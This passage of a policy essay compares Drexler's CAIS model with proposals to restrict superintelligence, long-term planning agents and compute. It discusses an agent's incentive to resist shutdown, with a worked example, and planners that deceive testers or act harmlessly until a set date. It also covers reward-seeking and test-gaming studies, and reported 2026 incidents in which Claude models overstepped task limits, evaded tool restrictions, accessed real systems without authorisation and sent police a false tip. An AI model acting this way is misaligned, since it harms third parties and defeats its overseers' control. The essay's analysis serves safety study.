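Cooperation is still fragile on these numbers. A state whose rival cooperates can get 100 instead of 95 by cheating, and a state whose rival cheats loses the full 100 if it keeps cooperating. Each therefore has a reason to seek domination whatever it expects the other to do. Drexler relied on verification to remove that temptation. To estimate how reliable verification must be, let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, and suppose that both sides return to an even race, worth zero on average, if they do. Cheating then brings 100(1 − *q*) on average,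 which is less than 95 once *q* exceeds 5 per cent.

That standard for inspectors is very low because Drexler assumed that cooperation is almost as rewarding as victory. He expected advanced AI to create so much wealth that a larger share of it would hardly matter. He conceded in a footnote that the figures might undervalue other satisfactions, such as crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory, and governments have fought over such things before.

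One state might see the benefits of cooperation long before the other. Drexler calls pressing the slower state to accept a bargain that benefits both "coercive cooperation". He borrowed a distinction between threats and warnings from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes what will happen anyway. A government can warn its rival that an unchecked race may destroy them both, which is easier to believe than a threat and less likely to provoke a fight.

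Drexler wanted to redirect the arms race towards defence and verification rather than stop it, as traditional agreements try to do, so that weapons companies and intelligence agencies would keep their work and have less reason to resist. This is politically shrewd, but it also means much of the offensive build-up happens first.

In the essay on arms races, Drexler predicted that secure software would be the first of the necessary abilities to arrive, followed by structured transparency and then a great expansion in manufacturing. Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons would come last, because they depend on all the rest. This timing is a serious difficulty, because states would have to get through a period in which AI could already upset the military balance but not yet stabilise it.

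A supporter of a pause made a related complaint in *AI Optimization Not Options or Optimism*, a reply to another of Drexler's essays. The reply compares the problem to William Tell's, who may never have shot an apple off his son's head before but had practised archery. Its author wants superintelligence eventually and would use a treaty to gain time for practice. The author also suggests that people may neglect scenarios in which AI goes well because those scenarios look like a negotiated slowdown, but admits that this is speculation about motives. The archery comparison is better, since Drexler's plan also needs institutions to practise verification before they depend on it.

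### What supporters of restrictions can use

Drexler has not taken a position on a legal ban on superintelligence, either in the 2019 report or in these later essays, but his writing about limiting AI in general is less neutral. In a summary of two years of the newsletter, he argued that people need not choose between limiting what AI can do and trusting it to have the right goals. He thought that if competing systems check one another and humans make the important choices, the tools that keep AI safe can be as capable as the AI they guard. Anyone who accepts this has much less reason to want to limit AI's capabilities.

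Supporters of a treaty could still adopt Drexler's work on verification almost unchanged. Each country would need to check the others' data centres without learning their secrets, and structured transparency suits this as well as it suits weapons inspection. His case against racing also supports their position. Governments often say that they must build powerful AI before a rival does, but that reason is weaker if nobody can be confident of winning.

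However, they could not simply borrow his figures, because much of the 95 for cooperation comes from the wealth and security that advanced AI would provide. If a treaty also banned that AI, the reward for complying might be 40. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would then need more than a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat.

The 2019 guidelines are easier to turn into law. A regulator could require testing before release, systems built from separate parts, and a division between AI that develops other AI and the products it makes. Drexler recommended all of these as good practice, but he did not recommend making developers wait for permission. A rule that did so would conflict with his aims of imposing little burden and leaving the pace of development unchanged.

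Drexler's planned defences would still be possible under the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed, if more limited services could design and run them. A ban on everything that performs at a superintelligent level would rule them out for as long as it lasted, and Miotti and colleagues had in mind at least 20 years. With good enforcement, though, that ban would also prevent the agents that the defences are meant to stop.

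## Which campaigns cite the report, and for what

Anthony Aguirre is the clearest example of a campaigner citing Drexler's 2019 report. He names Comprehensive AI Services in three versions of his essay on closing the gates to superintelligence, each time to argue that companies could build very capable AI without building one giant agent, and that Drexler had already described a way to do it. Aguirre represents the design fairly well, but he takes almost the opposite view to Drexler's on the economics, and part of his case for a legal limit depends on that difference.

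### From the main text to a footnote

Aguirre published the essay in November 2023 and revised it several times. The February and September 2024 versions mention Drexler when discussing what people would give up if the law stopped AI models from growing any larger. Aguirre thought they might give up surprisingly little, partly because developers can get more out of existing models by connecting them to one another and to ordinary software. For example, ChatGPT could already do sophisticated calculations by writing programs for Mathematica, a mathematics package.

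He then named three proposals for building AI out of parts: CAIS, the Open Agency Architecture and Cognitive Emulation. In the Open Agency Architecture, proposed by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, people and AI build a formal model of the world, people state which outcomes they will accept, and software checks a proof that a plan meets those conditions before anyone carries it out. Cognitive Emulation is a proposal from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people can follow the reasoning and predict what the systems cannot do.

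Aguirre said all these authors believe that their designs are much safer and easier to control than a single agent, and that the parts together could still transform the world. But he added that such systems may take more work to create, and may be less powerful, than one agent that a company trains by "brute force" on a very wide range of tasks. He thought a limit on computing power would help by removing that alternative.

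When Aguirre rewrote the essay as *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, he moved the names to a footnote (note 127 in the PDF, and note 4 in chapter 9 of the web edition, *Engineering the future*). The paragraph on composite systems is still in the main text, so he relied on the idea as much as before, but readers who skip the notes will not learn that it predates his essay.

He changed the wording too. He no longer named Cognitive Emulation, which was now covered by "and others". He no longer said that modular systems may be less powerful, only that they might require more engineering effort. He had earlier described the limit as eliminating a dangerous alternative, but now he said it made the safer path "also the more practical one".

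The policy is the same, though it sounds milder. Dropping the remark about power matters more. A government that asks companies to do extra engineering is asking for money and time. If the result is also weaker, it is asking its own country to accept less capable AI than it could have had, which is much harder to defend if rivals refuse to do the same.

### How far the design matches

Aguirre was right that Drexler thought services were safer than a single agent. Drexler argued that developers can examine each part of CAIS because it keeps the development of new abilities separate from the products. For instance, they can test a program that predicts what people would approve of, without wondering whether a larger agent around it has a reason to deceive them. They can also reuse parts that have proved reliable, such as a vision system.

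Separate systems also make second opinions more useful. Drexler cited an argument that AGI agents with the same knowledge, goals and way of making decisions would in effect be one agent, so asking a second one would add little.

Aguirre's phrase "modular, interpretable AI" matches Drexler's idea less closely. Drexler expected neural networks to be hard to interpret, perhaps permanently, and devoted a chapter to controlling them anyway. Aguirre accepted that some components might be black boxes. But in 2024 he also wrote that developers should discourage AI systems from exchanging compressed data or network updates in ways people could no longer understand, even though these might be more efficient.

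He was also more confident than Drexler about control. The 2025 footnote cites Drexler after he says that the composite system would be highly capable "in a strictly controllable way", but Drexler did not promise strict control. Drexler wrote that the features of his model would reduce the problem of controlling AGI without solving it, and he warned that services could help people build the agents that others feared.

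The Keep The Future Human chapter describes how people might get the guarantee by writing programs and then formally proving things about them, an idea Aguirre credits to Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Dalrymple. Drexler, whose translator needed no formal definition of its task, put much less weight on formal methods. Aguirre's tool AI therefore resembles Drexler's in structure but takes its standard of proof from other researchers.

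The largest mismatch is about scale. Aguirre cited CAIS as an alternative to superintelligence, but it is a model of another way to reach superintelligence. He wanted to keep the general capability of AI at roughly the human level, while Drexler's services together pass that level in every field, with very little human intervention in the basic research. In an early version of the essay, Aguirre wrote that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed would probably amount to a highly superhuman AI, which is a fair description of mature CAIS.

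He seems to have noticed the difficulty, because in the same early version he admitted that the AI systems he would permit might already be powerful enough to create superhuman general-purpose AI if developers connected enough of them. He thought the result would be more manageable than one enormous neural network, and that people who had agreed on one limit would find it easier to add others. In the corresponding passage of the 2025 chapter, he says only that people could fail to manage the permitted systems. The earlier admission was more useful because readers could learn from it that a law against giant models might not prevent superintelligence.

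A campaigner could, in principle, adopt the architecture and leave out the automated research. A country could allow companies to sell products built from many components and still forbid them to hand AI research over to machines. But in Drexler's model, the collection of services is general because automated development can supply any service it lacks. Without that, people would have a large and useful set of tools, and human engineers would have to fill each gap. This may be exactly what Aguirre wants, though it falls well short of what Drexler means by "comprehensive" in the model's name.

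### The reversed premise

In his argument about effort, Drexler said that an AGI agent would need everything an automated AI research industry needs to improve itself without help, and every skill in a full set of services to do any job. All of this would have to fit into one autonomous system that modifies itself, and Drexler found it hard to see what anyone would gain from combining it that way.

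He suspected that the agent looked simpler only because theorists had left out the hard parts. They wrote that it "improves itself" without explaining how the research would get done. He replied that if they could assume a breakthrough in machine learning, so could he, and the same breakthrough would make services easier to develop.

Drexler also considered two arguments that AGI agents are unavoidable. One is that any AI able to improve itself might become such an agent, and he thought automated research answered this. The other is that agents might offer something so valuable that nobody could resist building them, and he thought the ability to develop any service answered that. He concluded that agents seemed "more difficult to implement, more risky, and no more valuable in application".

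Aguirre, by contrast, argues that the single agent is the easy option and possibly the stronger one, so companies will choose it unless the law forbids it. If Drexler is right, most developers have little reason to want what a limit on computing power would forbid, and the limit would mainly stop the few who build agents anyway, whereas if Aguirre is right, it would have to redirect the whole industry.

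Aguirre does not misquote Drexler. In the 2024 versions, the sentence about what the authors believed ends before Aguirre mentions the drawback, and he never attributes it to Drexler. Aguirre was also describing three designs together, and Dalrymple's would take a great deal of extra work because it requires a formal model of the world. Still, a reader who had not read the 2019 report would probably conclude that Drexler had conceded the point about cost, when he had disputed it.

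Drexler wrote that engineers begin with the parts and combine them, as the makers of self-driving cars were already doing. He thought the critics who had raised high development costs were assuming the reverse, that engineers would begin with one system that could do everything and then have the extra job of dividing it into parts.

That answer was reasonable in 2019 but weaker by the time Aguirre wrote, because companies were by then starting with a single general model and adapting it to many different jobs. For such a company, splitting the work among specialised systems can take extra effort, contrary to what Drexler said.

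Drexler and Aguirre also disagree less directly than it seems, because they had different systems in mind. Drexler was arguing against a self-modifying agent that would need new ideas before anyone could build it. Aguirre was worried about a very large neural network that companies could build with known methods and more computing power. The agent could be harder to build than a set of services, while the neural network is easier.

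Drexler allowed that AI might acquire general learning ability only through open-ended, human-like experience, and that such large, general training runs carry special risks. Even then, he suggested, developers could use the resulting system to produce compact ones with bounded tasks. So in some cases he would have kept the kind of system Aguirre contrasts with tool AI, and used it to make services. A limit strict enough to prevent the largest training runs could also rule out that use.

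Drexler's remark that AGI is likely to arrive "unless actively prevented" would have supported Aguirre's case better than the chapters he relied on. Drexler thought scientific curiosity and the widespread desire to realise an old dream would encourage people to build open-ended agents, even though military and commercial competition did not require them. Someone can therefore accept that agents are a poor investment and still want a law against them. Drexler also listed the incentives to take other paths, and to break safety guidelines, among subjects that needed more study.

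Aguirre reported in the Keep The Future Human chapter that companies had already begun to make smaller, more specialised models because large ones are expensive to run. They do this by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Drexler had listed distillation among the ways to restrict what a system knows, so companies had a commercial reason to build bounded systems even without a law. This only partly supports Drexler, because somebody must train the large model before anyone can distil it.

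In 2024, Aguirre cited Drexler's 2019 report but not his 2023 reassessment. In the reassessment, Drexler moved somewhat closer to Aguirre's view on how hard general agents are to build, though not on whether they are worth building. Citing both would have strengthened the case for a limit and made the account of Drexler's views more accurate.

Aguirre and Drexler also disagreed about competition. Aguirre argued in the early version that people cannot stably keep control of very advanced AI while countries or companies compete, because competitors will hand over more and more decisions to keep up. Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing that competitive pressure provides little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI, and his warfare example follows the same reasoning. Aguirre did not address Drexler's claim in the passages that cite CAIS, although it is one of the report's main reasons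 for thinking that people could remain in charge without a halt.

### Similar ideas without a citation

Drexler's influence is easy to overestimate. Karnofsky was writing about "tool AI" seven years before the 2019 report, so a campaign that uses the term may not have taken it from Drexler. Programmers were building large systems from smaller ones long before that, as Drexler himself pointed out. Aguirre wrote in an early footnote that there is probably no "bright line" between superhuman AI and highly superhuman AI. This sounds like Drexler on services and agents, but lawyers have used the expression for decades, so it may not come from him.

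A more distinctive claim is better evidence that a proposal draws on the report. Few people had argued that a collection of systems could have general intelligence when none of its members does. Aguirre makes this claim about composite systems and names Drexler when he does, which shows that he drew on the report.

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler helped found in 1986, announced two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers about where AI might go. One of them, the Tool AI Pathway, imagines powerful but controllable systems with limited agency that provide many of the benefits people usually expect from AGI. The announcement does not mention Drexler or CAIS, but launch notices seldom contain references, so this is weak evidence about what Petrini and Erkers had read.

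The idea could have reached them in several ways. Petrini and Erkers developed the scenarios through interviews and rounds of comments, and Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI Pathway. The institute also recorded a podcast in which he discussed its weaknesses. Drexler's old connection with the organisation is another possible route, though an institute's staff do not necessarily share a founder's views almost forty years later.

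The content gives some reason to think that Aguirre was a closer influence than Drexler. In the discussion under the Foresight Institute announcement, one of the project's organizers wrote that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared. Aguirre makes a similar case for waiting. Drexler, by contrast, argued that AGI agents would become less worth building as services improved, because the services would already do what people wanted from them.

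| Text | Reference to CAIS | Claim it shares with Drexler | Relevant claim missing from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's essay, versions of February and September 2024 | Main text | Modular systems are safer than a single agent and could together transform the world | AGI agents are harder to build and no more valuable |
| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | Footnote | A system can be general and capable as a whole when none of its components is close to AGI | Services can reach a superintelligent level, with AI doing the research |
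| Foresight Institute announcement, 2025 | None | People can get many of the benefits of AGI without building it | Bounded services can include agents |

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns with Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, recommended tool AI in October 2024 as an alternative to an arms race. In *The Hopium Wars* he argued against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by expanding quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. He thought that only the machines would win a race between the United States and China to build AGI.

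This resembles what Drexler wrote about arms races seven months later, but the reasons differ. Tegmark objects that the winner would lose control of what it had built, while Drexler argues that no government can be confident of winning and that a rival which expects to lose might attack first. These people are harder to sort into camps because Tegmark associated the entente strategy with the RAND Corporation, whose European branch now employs Drexler.

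Tegmark had a more direct route to the idea of tool AI than the 2019 report. Aguirre thanked him for comments on an early manuscript of the gates essay, and thanked Dalrymple for thoughts about limits on computation. People in this part of the debate read one another's drafts, and some work in the same organisation, so similarities between their proposals most likely come from talking to each other. One of them may well have read Drexler first, but their agreement is not a set of independent endorsements of his model.

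Miotti and colleagues wrote that they made their plan because they had found no other that tried to address the whole problem of extinction risk from AI. This is some evidence that the plan as a whole originated separately from Drexler's report, though they could still have taken parts of it from elsewhere. Drexler's report would hardly have counted as such a plan anyway, since it did not offer a programme that a government could adopt.

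CAIS would also be an awkward source for Miotti and colleagues. They started from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and concluded that attempts to build superintelligence would put humanity at risk. Drexler also thought a single agent of that kind would be very dangerous, but he wanted people to use superintelligent-level services for defence. A campaigner who quoted his warnings about agents would eventually have to address that proposal, because anyone persuaded by it would want to exempt such services from the ban.

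## Limits on autonomy

Most of Drexler's warnings about AI concern agents, so a proposal to restrict agents ought to fit his 2019 report better than a ban on superintelligence does. Three proposals of this kind appeared in 2024 and 2025. Cohen and colleagues would outlaw very capable agents that plan far ahead. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, oppose building systems that write and run their own code without preset limits. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning and a co-author of Cohen's, wants developers to build a system that explains and predicts but does not act. Drexler's arguments give more support to restricting open-ended goals, which worry Cohen and Bengio most, than to restricting agents as such.

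### A ban on long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that produces plans and prefers one to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. Their argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's behaviour and a training program adjusts the system to score higher. Suppose a system has learned to maximise its total reward over many years. People control the reward and might one day withhold it, so the system can expect more reward if it takes control of its source and stops anyone from interfering.

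The argument also holds without reward. A planner with almost any long-term goal is less likely to achieve it if people switch it off or change the goal, so it too has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control.

Testing may not reveal such a fault as it ordinarily would in a product, because a capable planner may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If the testers give it a real chance to escape control, the test could cause the disaster. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which takes up Cohen's argument, adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date, by which time people will be using it everywhere.

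Cohen and colleagues want mandatory reporting and legal controls on production in place before such a system exists, because a regulator who cannot learn much by testing the finished agent has to monitor what goes into making it.

The definition is hard to apply to a neural network that learned to plan from thousands of different tasks. An engineer who writes a planning program can tell from the code how far ahead it plans, but nobody can read a time horizon off such a network, and its developers may never have chosen one. A regulator would have to infer the horizon from how the network was trained, and would probably end up restricting some systems whose goals don't extend beyond the current job.

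### Levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reviewed research on agents and recent agent products. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their five-level scale of autonomy classifies programs by how much of their behaviour the AI model determines.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
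|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | When the program takes one preset path or another | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What the program does with functions |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | No fixed limit on functions |

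The authors oppose only the last level, full autonomy. They think semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, though how much better depends on the task and on what the people involved do. To show why human control matters, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error.

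An inspector can often place a product on the scale by reading the surrounding program, without understanding the neural network. The top level is harder to apply because coding assistants write and run new code every day, so the ban depends on whether that code goes "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sealed test environment has constraints, but the same agent may have hardly any on a company's live servers, and the scale does not specify how many would be enough.

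### An AI that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and try to keep only intelligence. Their system combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

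Both parts are supposed to keep track of uncertainty. Instead of choosing the likeliest theory and reasoning as if it were true, the system averages over all the theories, giving each a weight equal to its probability in light of the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database. There is a 90 per cent chance that a backup exists, in which case the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent. Without a backup, the chance of serious harm is 90 per cent. A system that used only the most likely theory, that a backup exists, would put the risk at 1 per cent. Weighting both theories by their probability gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 9.9 per cent, and a cautious operator would refuse the request. In practice there are far too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and its estimate can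 be inaccurate.

The deletion request also illustrates one intended use, as a guardrail that blocks another AI's risky actions. The other two are helping human scientists and helping researchers design smarter AI more safely. Bengio and colleagues consider this last job particularly dangerous to give to agents.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. If people believe its forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. One proposed safeguard is a fixed training objective that does not depend on what happens after the system answers. Another is to ask the system only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody read the prediction.

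This design answers some of Yudkowsky's earlier objections to tool AI, because training does not reward explanations for their effect on the reader. But a short program could still turn the system into an agent, as it can with a chatbot, so the proposal needs rules about who may connect the system and to what.

### Where Drexler agrees

Cohen's and Bengio's proposals share the argument that people should not build a very capable system with an open-ended goal, because it will tend to seek power and resist correction, and nobody can yet show by testing that a particular system will not. Mitchell and colleagues rely much less on this argument. Handing control to a machine that makes mistakes, leaks private data or can be defrauded is risky even if the machine does not seek power, so most of their case would hold even if the argument about power were answered.

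Drexler accepted that open-ended goals are dangerous. In section 19 of the report, he did not dispute that survival, resources and the other aims on Bostrom's list would help an agent with a goal of indefinite scope and duration. But Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Drexler reasoned that, if so, developers can give a superintelligent-level system a small, time-limited goal, and pursuing the aims on Bostrom's list would then waste resources.

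Whether an agent gains by preventing its own shutdown can depend on how long its job lasts. In a made-up example, an agent earns one point a day and has a 1 per cent chance each day of being switched off permanently. It could spend 30 days, earning nothing, on making itself impossible to switch off. In a ten-day job it has no time to finish this, so it should just work, and it can expect about 9.5 points. In a 1,000-day job, it can expect about 99 points if it just works and about 717 if it protects itself first, even allowing for the chance that someone switches it off during the 30 days. Protecting itself first gives the higher expected score once the job lasts longer than about four months.

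The example equally supports Cohen's focus on long-term planning and Drexler's confidence in short tasks. The result also depends on how long protection is assumed to take. If it took an hour instead of 30 days, it would become worthwhile in a job of about three days, so a more capable agent needs a shorter time limit.

A time limit alone is not enough, because the task has to limit the means as well as the goal. Drexler knew this from a conversation around 1990 with Minsky, who pointed out that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

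### Agents as safe products

Drexler did not conclude that developers should avoid agents. In section 7, he discussed agents that learn through curiosity and imagination in realistic environments. He argued that learning human skills does not entail learning human life goals, even though such training seems the most likely to produce a machine with its own goals. He thought the special risks of this training came from the skills themselves, because flexible action is useful on a battlefield and in political manipulation.

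In section 6, Drexler described how prediction and action could be combined. One model predicts the outcome of an action, another predicts whether people would approve of that outcome, and a car uses both predictions to decide how to steer. The predictors are fixed functions that only output predictions. The design came six years before Bengio's guardrail and is close to it, except that Drexler was willing to let an agent drive the car.

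According to Section 16, if *N* copies of a driving agent share what they learn, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time. Developers can test each update before releasing it, and if they promptly correct every new kind of error, the chance that any particular car is the one to encounter it is at most 1/*N*. With a million cars, each passenger's risk from a new kind of error is at most one in a million.

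The calculation assumes that errors occur one at a time and that somebody notices them. An agent that behaves well until a set date violates both assumptions, since every copy would fail on the same day. Shared learning therefore addresses Mitchell's concern about ordinary mistakes well but Cohen's concern about deception poorly.

Of the three proposals, Cohen's draws its line closest to Drexler's, because it depends on what a system is planning for and does not restrict short-term agents. Mitchell's scale, like Aguirre's, can be either looser or stricter than Drexler's line. On Mitchell's scale, a trading program that pursues money indefinitely stays below the top level if it only chooses among preset functions, while an agent used for one afternoon could reach that level by writing its own code.

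### Does training produce reward-seekers?

Cohen's argument begins with a system that tries to maximise its reward, but in section 18 Drexler denied that reinforcement learning has to produce one. He distinguished the training program, which assigns rewards, from the agent it produces. The program uses the reward to adjust the agent, which need not value the reward or even represent it. DeepMind's researchers, for instance, had to rescale the scores from different Atari games during training, which would make little sense if the scores measured how much the agent valued each result.

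*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues in July 2026, presents a way to check whether a model cares about its instructions or about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They avoided putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

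Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

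The effect also appeared on questions with no moral stakes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

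These results are consistent with section 18, where Drexler claimed only that reinforcement learning need not have this outcome, but they make that claim much less reassuring. They are also not enough to support Cohen's argument, because wanting a high score on the present task is a bounded goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect a longer-term aim, and only the longer-term aim gives it a clear reason to resist control.

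The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The different result could have several explanations, including differences in how much training the models received and how varied it was.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

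The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form gives the change in a trait's average level as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is reproductive success and *w̄* is its average. Suppose half of a model's attempts show some habit, and that attempts with the habit succeed 80 per cent of the time and the rest 60 per cent. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the habit's share would rise from 50 to about 57 per cent in one round. The habit need not cause the success. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action, and an unrewarded trait that tended to accompany quality spread anyway. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread at all.

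Suppose a developer divides training equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in one of them helps in 1 per cent of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly suggests that enough variety can make such reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

In section 17, Drexler asked why anyone would train a single system to converse, drive and do AI research, and expected reinforcement learning to produce focused components instead. If the prediction that varied training encourages reward-seeking is right, focused training would also make reward-seeking less likely, which would support his advice for a reason he did not give. None of these studies tested this by training a full set of separate services.

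### Bounded tasks and unbounded means

AI agents did not always stay within the bounds of their tasks in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

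In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the police found the message marked as spam and had never received it as a lead.

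Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given. The false tip looks more like the result of a badly specified task than persistence, since filling in a form was a reasonable way to interpret it. Neither kind of failure required a long-term goal.

More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

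Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Such incidents therefore appear extremely rare, though probably in part because most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. The 43 British runs are better evidence of what a model does when it has such an opportunity, but only for a model instructed to attack something.

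Confusion about the simulation explains only some of this behaviour. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and attacked anyway. Yet Anthropic found that in these four incidents the models kept trying to solve their exercise and never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents, though some tried to abandon the task.

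The models' behaviour is good evidence for Drexler's narrower claim, because they did not seek power when given a small assignment. But it counts against reading him to mean that a bounded goal keeps behaviour bounded. Minsky's chess machine also had a bounded goal, and its behaviour was not bounded. A task such as retrieving one piece of data ends when the model has the data, but having an end point does not limit whose computers the model may enter to get it.

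### Systems that Drexler did not recommend

A defender of the 2019 report can reply that nobody built these systems as Drexler advised. He wanted tasks limited in scope, time and resources, and training that penalised side effects and unnecessary abilities. The o3 versions came from a general model without safety training. Claude is also a general model, and in these tests its abilities and internet access went far beyond what a fetching tool or a practice network required.

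The reply is fair but incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* supports part of it, reporting that in recent internal tests in the company's sealed environments, monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, though models did exploit configuration mistakes. Limits that engineers enforced from outside therefore held better than those that existed only in the instructions or the testers' minds.

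If defenders of Drexler's claim attribute every failure to a badly bounded service, the claim cannot be tested. A proper test would take a system with narrow training, a real penalty for side effects and only the access it needs, then give it a task that it could finish more easily by overstepping its bounds. None of the 2026 incidents was such a test. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Whether developers would give up general models for something closer to Drexler's design depends partly on commercial incentives.

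The incidents also show legislators a gap in what the proposals cover. A ban on long-term planners would not obviously cover a model that works on a single exercise and then stops. Mitchell's top level might cover a model that writes its own attack code on the open internet, but it might not cover one that sends a form to the police, which takes only a browser and a few preset functions. A guardrail like Bengio's might have blocked the false tip if it had to approve every submission. A much simpler rule that a test agent cannot submit forms to websites outside the test might also have blocked it. Drexler's case for restricting access at the boundary supports that rule, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether Claude is an agent.

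## Limits on generality and computing power

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, called for a limit that also avoids the question of what counts as an agent. Inspectors can count the calculations that go into a neural network without knowing what the network is for or whether it acts by itself. He wanted to combine the limit with controls built into computer chips, stricter liability and graded safety rules. He argued that it would help companies build capable AI out of separate parts, as in CAIS. Drexler expected AI to develop that way, but only because specialised parts are efficient, which does not imply any limit on what the parts know or can do together.

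### The caps and how they changed

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Aguirre proposed one cap on the total operations used to produce a model and another on the operations per second while it runs. In an early version of his essay, he called the caps *N* and *M* and left governments to choose the values.

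Under the September 2024 version, countries would register training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and any cluster of chips capable of 10¹⁶ operations per second would need a remote custodian's permission to keep computing. In footnotes, Aguirre also treated these figures as cut-offs. OpenAI had used roughly 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and he thought that number might separate AI that competes with people from AI that surpasses them.

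He also estimated that a model producing seven word fragments a second would keep up with human thought. According to leaked information, GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations per fragment, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at that speed. A system limited to 10¹⁶ operations per second could therefore run one copy of GPT-4 at roughly two and a half times human speed.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the following March, Aguirre proposed initial caps of 10²⁷ operations for training an AI system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, with compulsory reporting starting at 10²⁵ and 10¹⁸ respectively. The training cap was now higher than the computation used to train any existing AI system.

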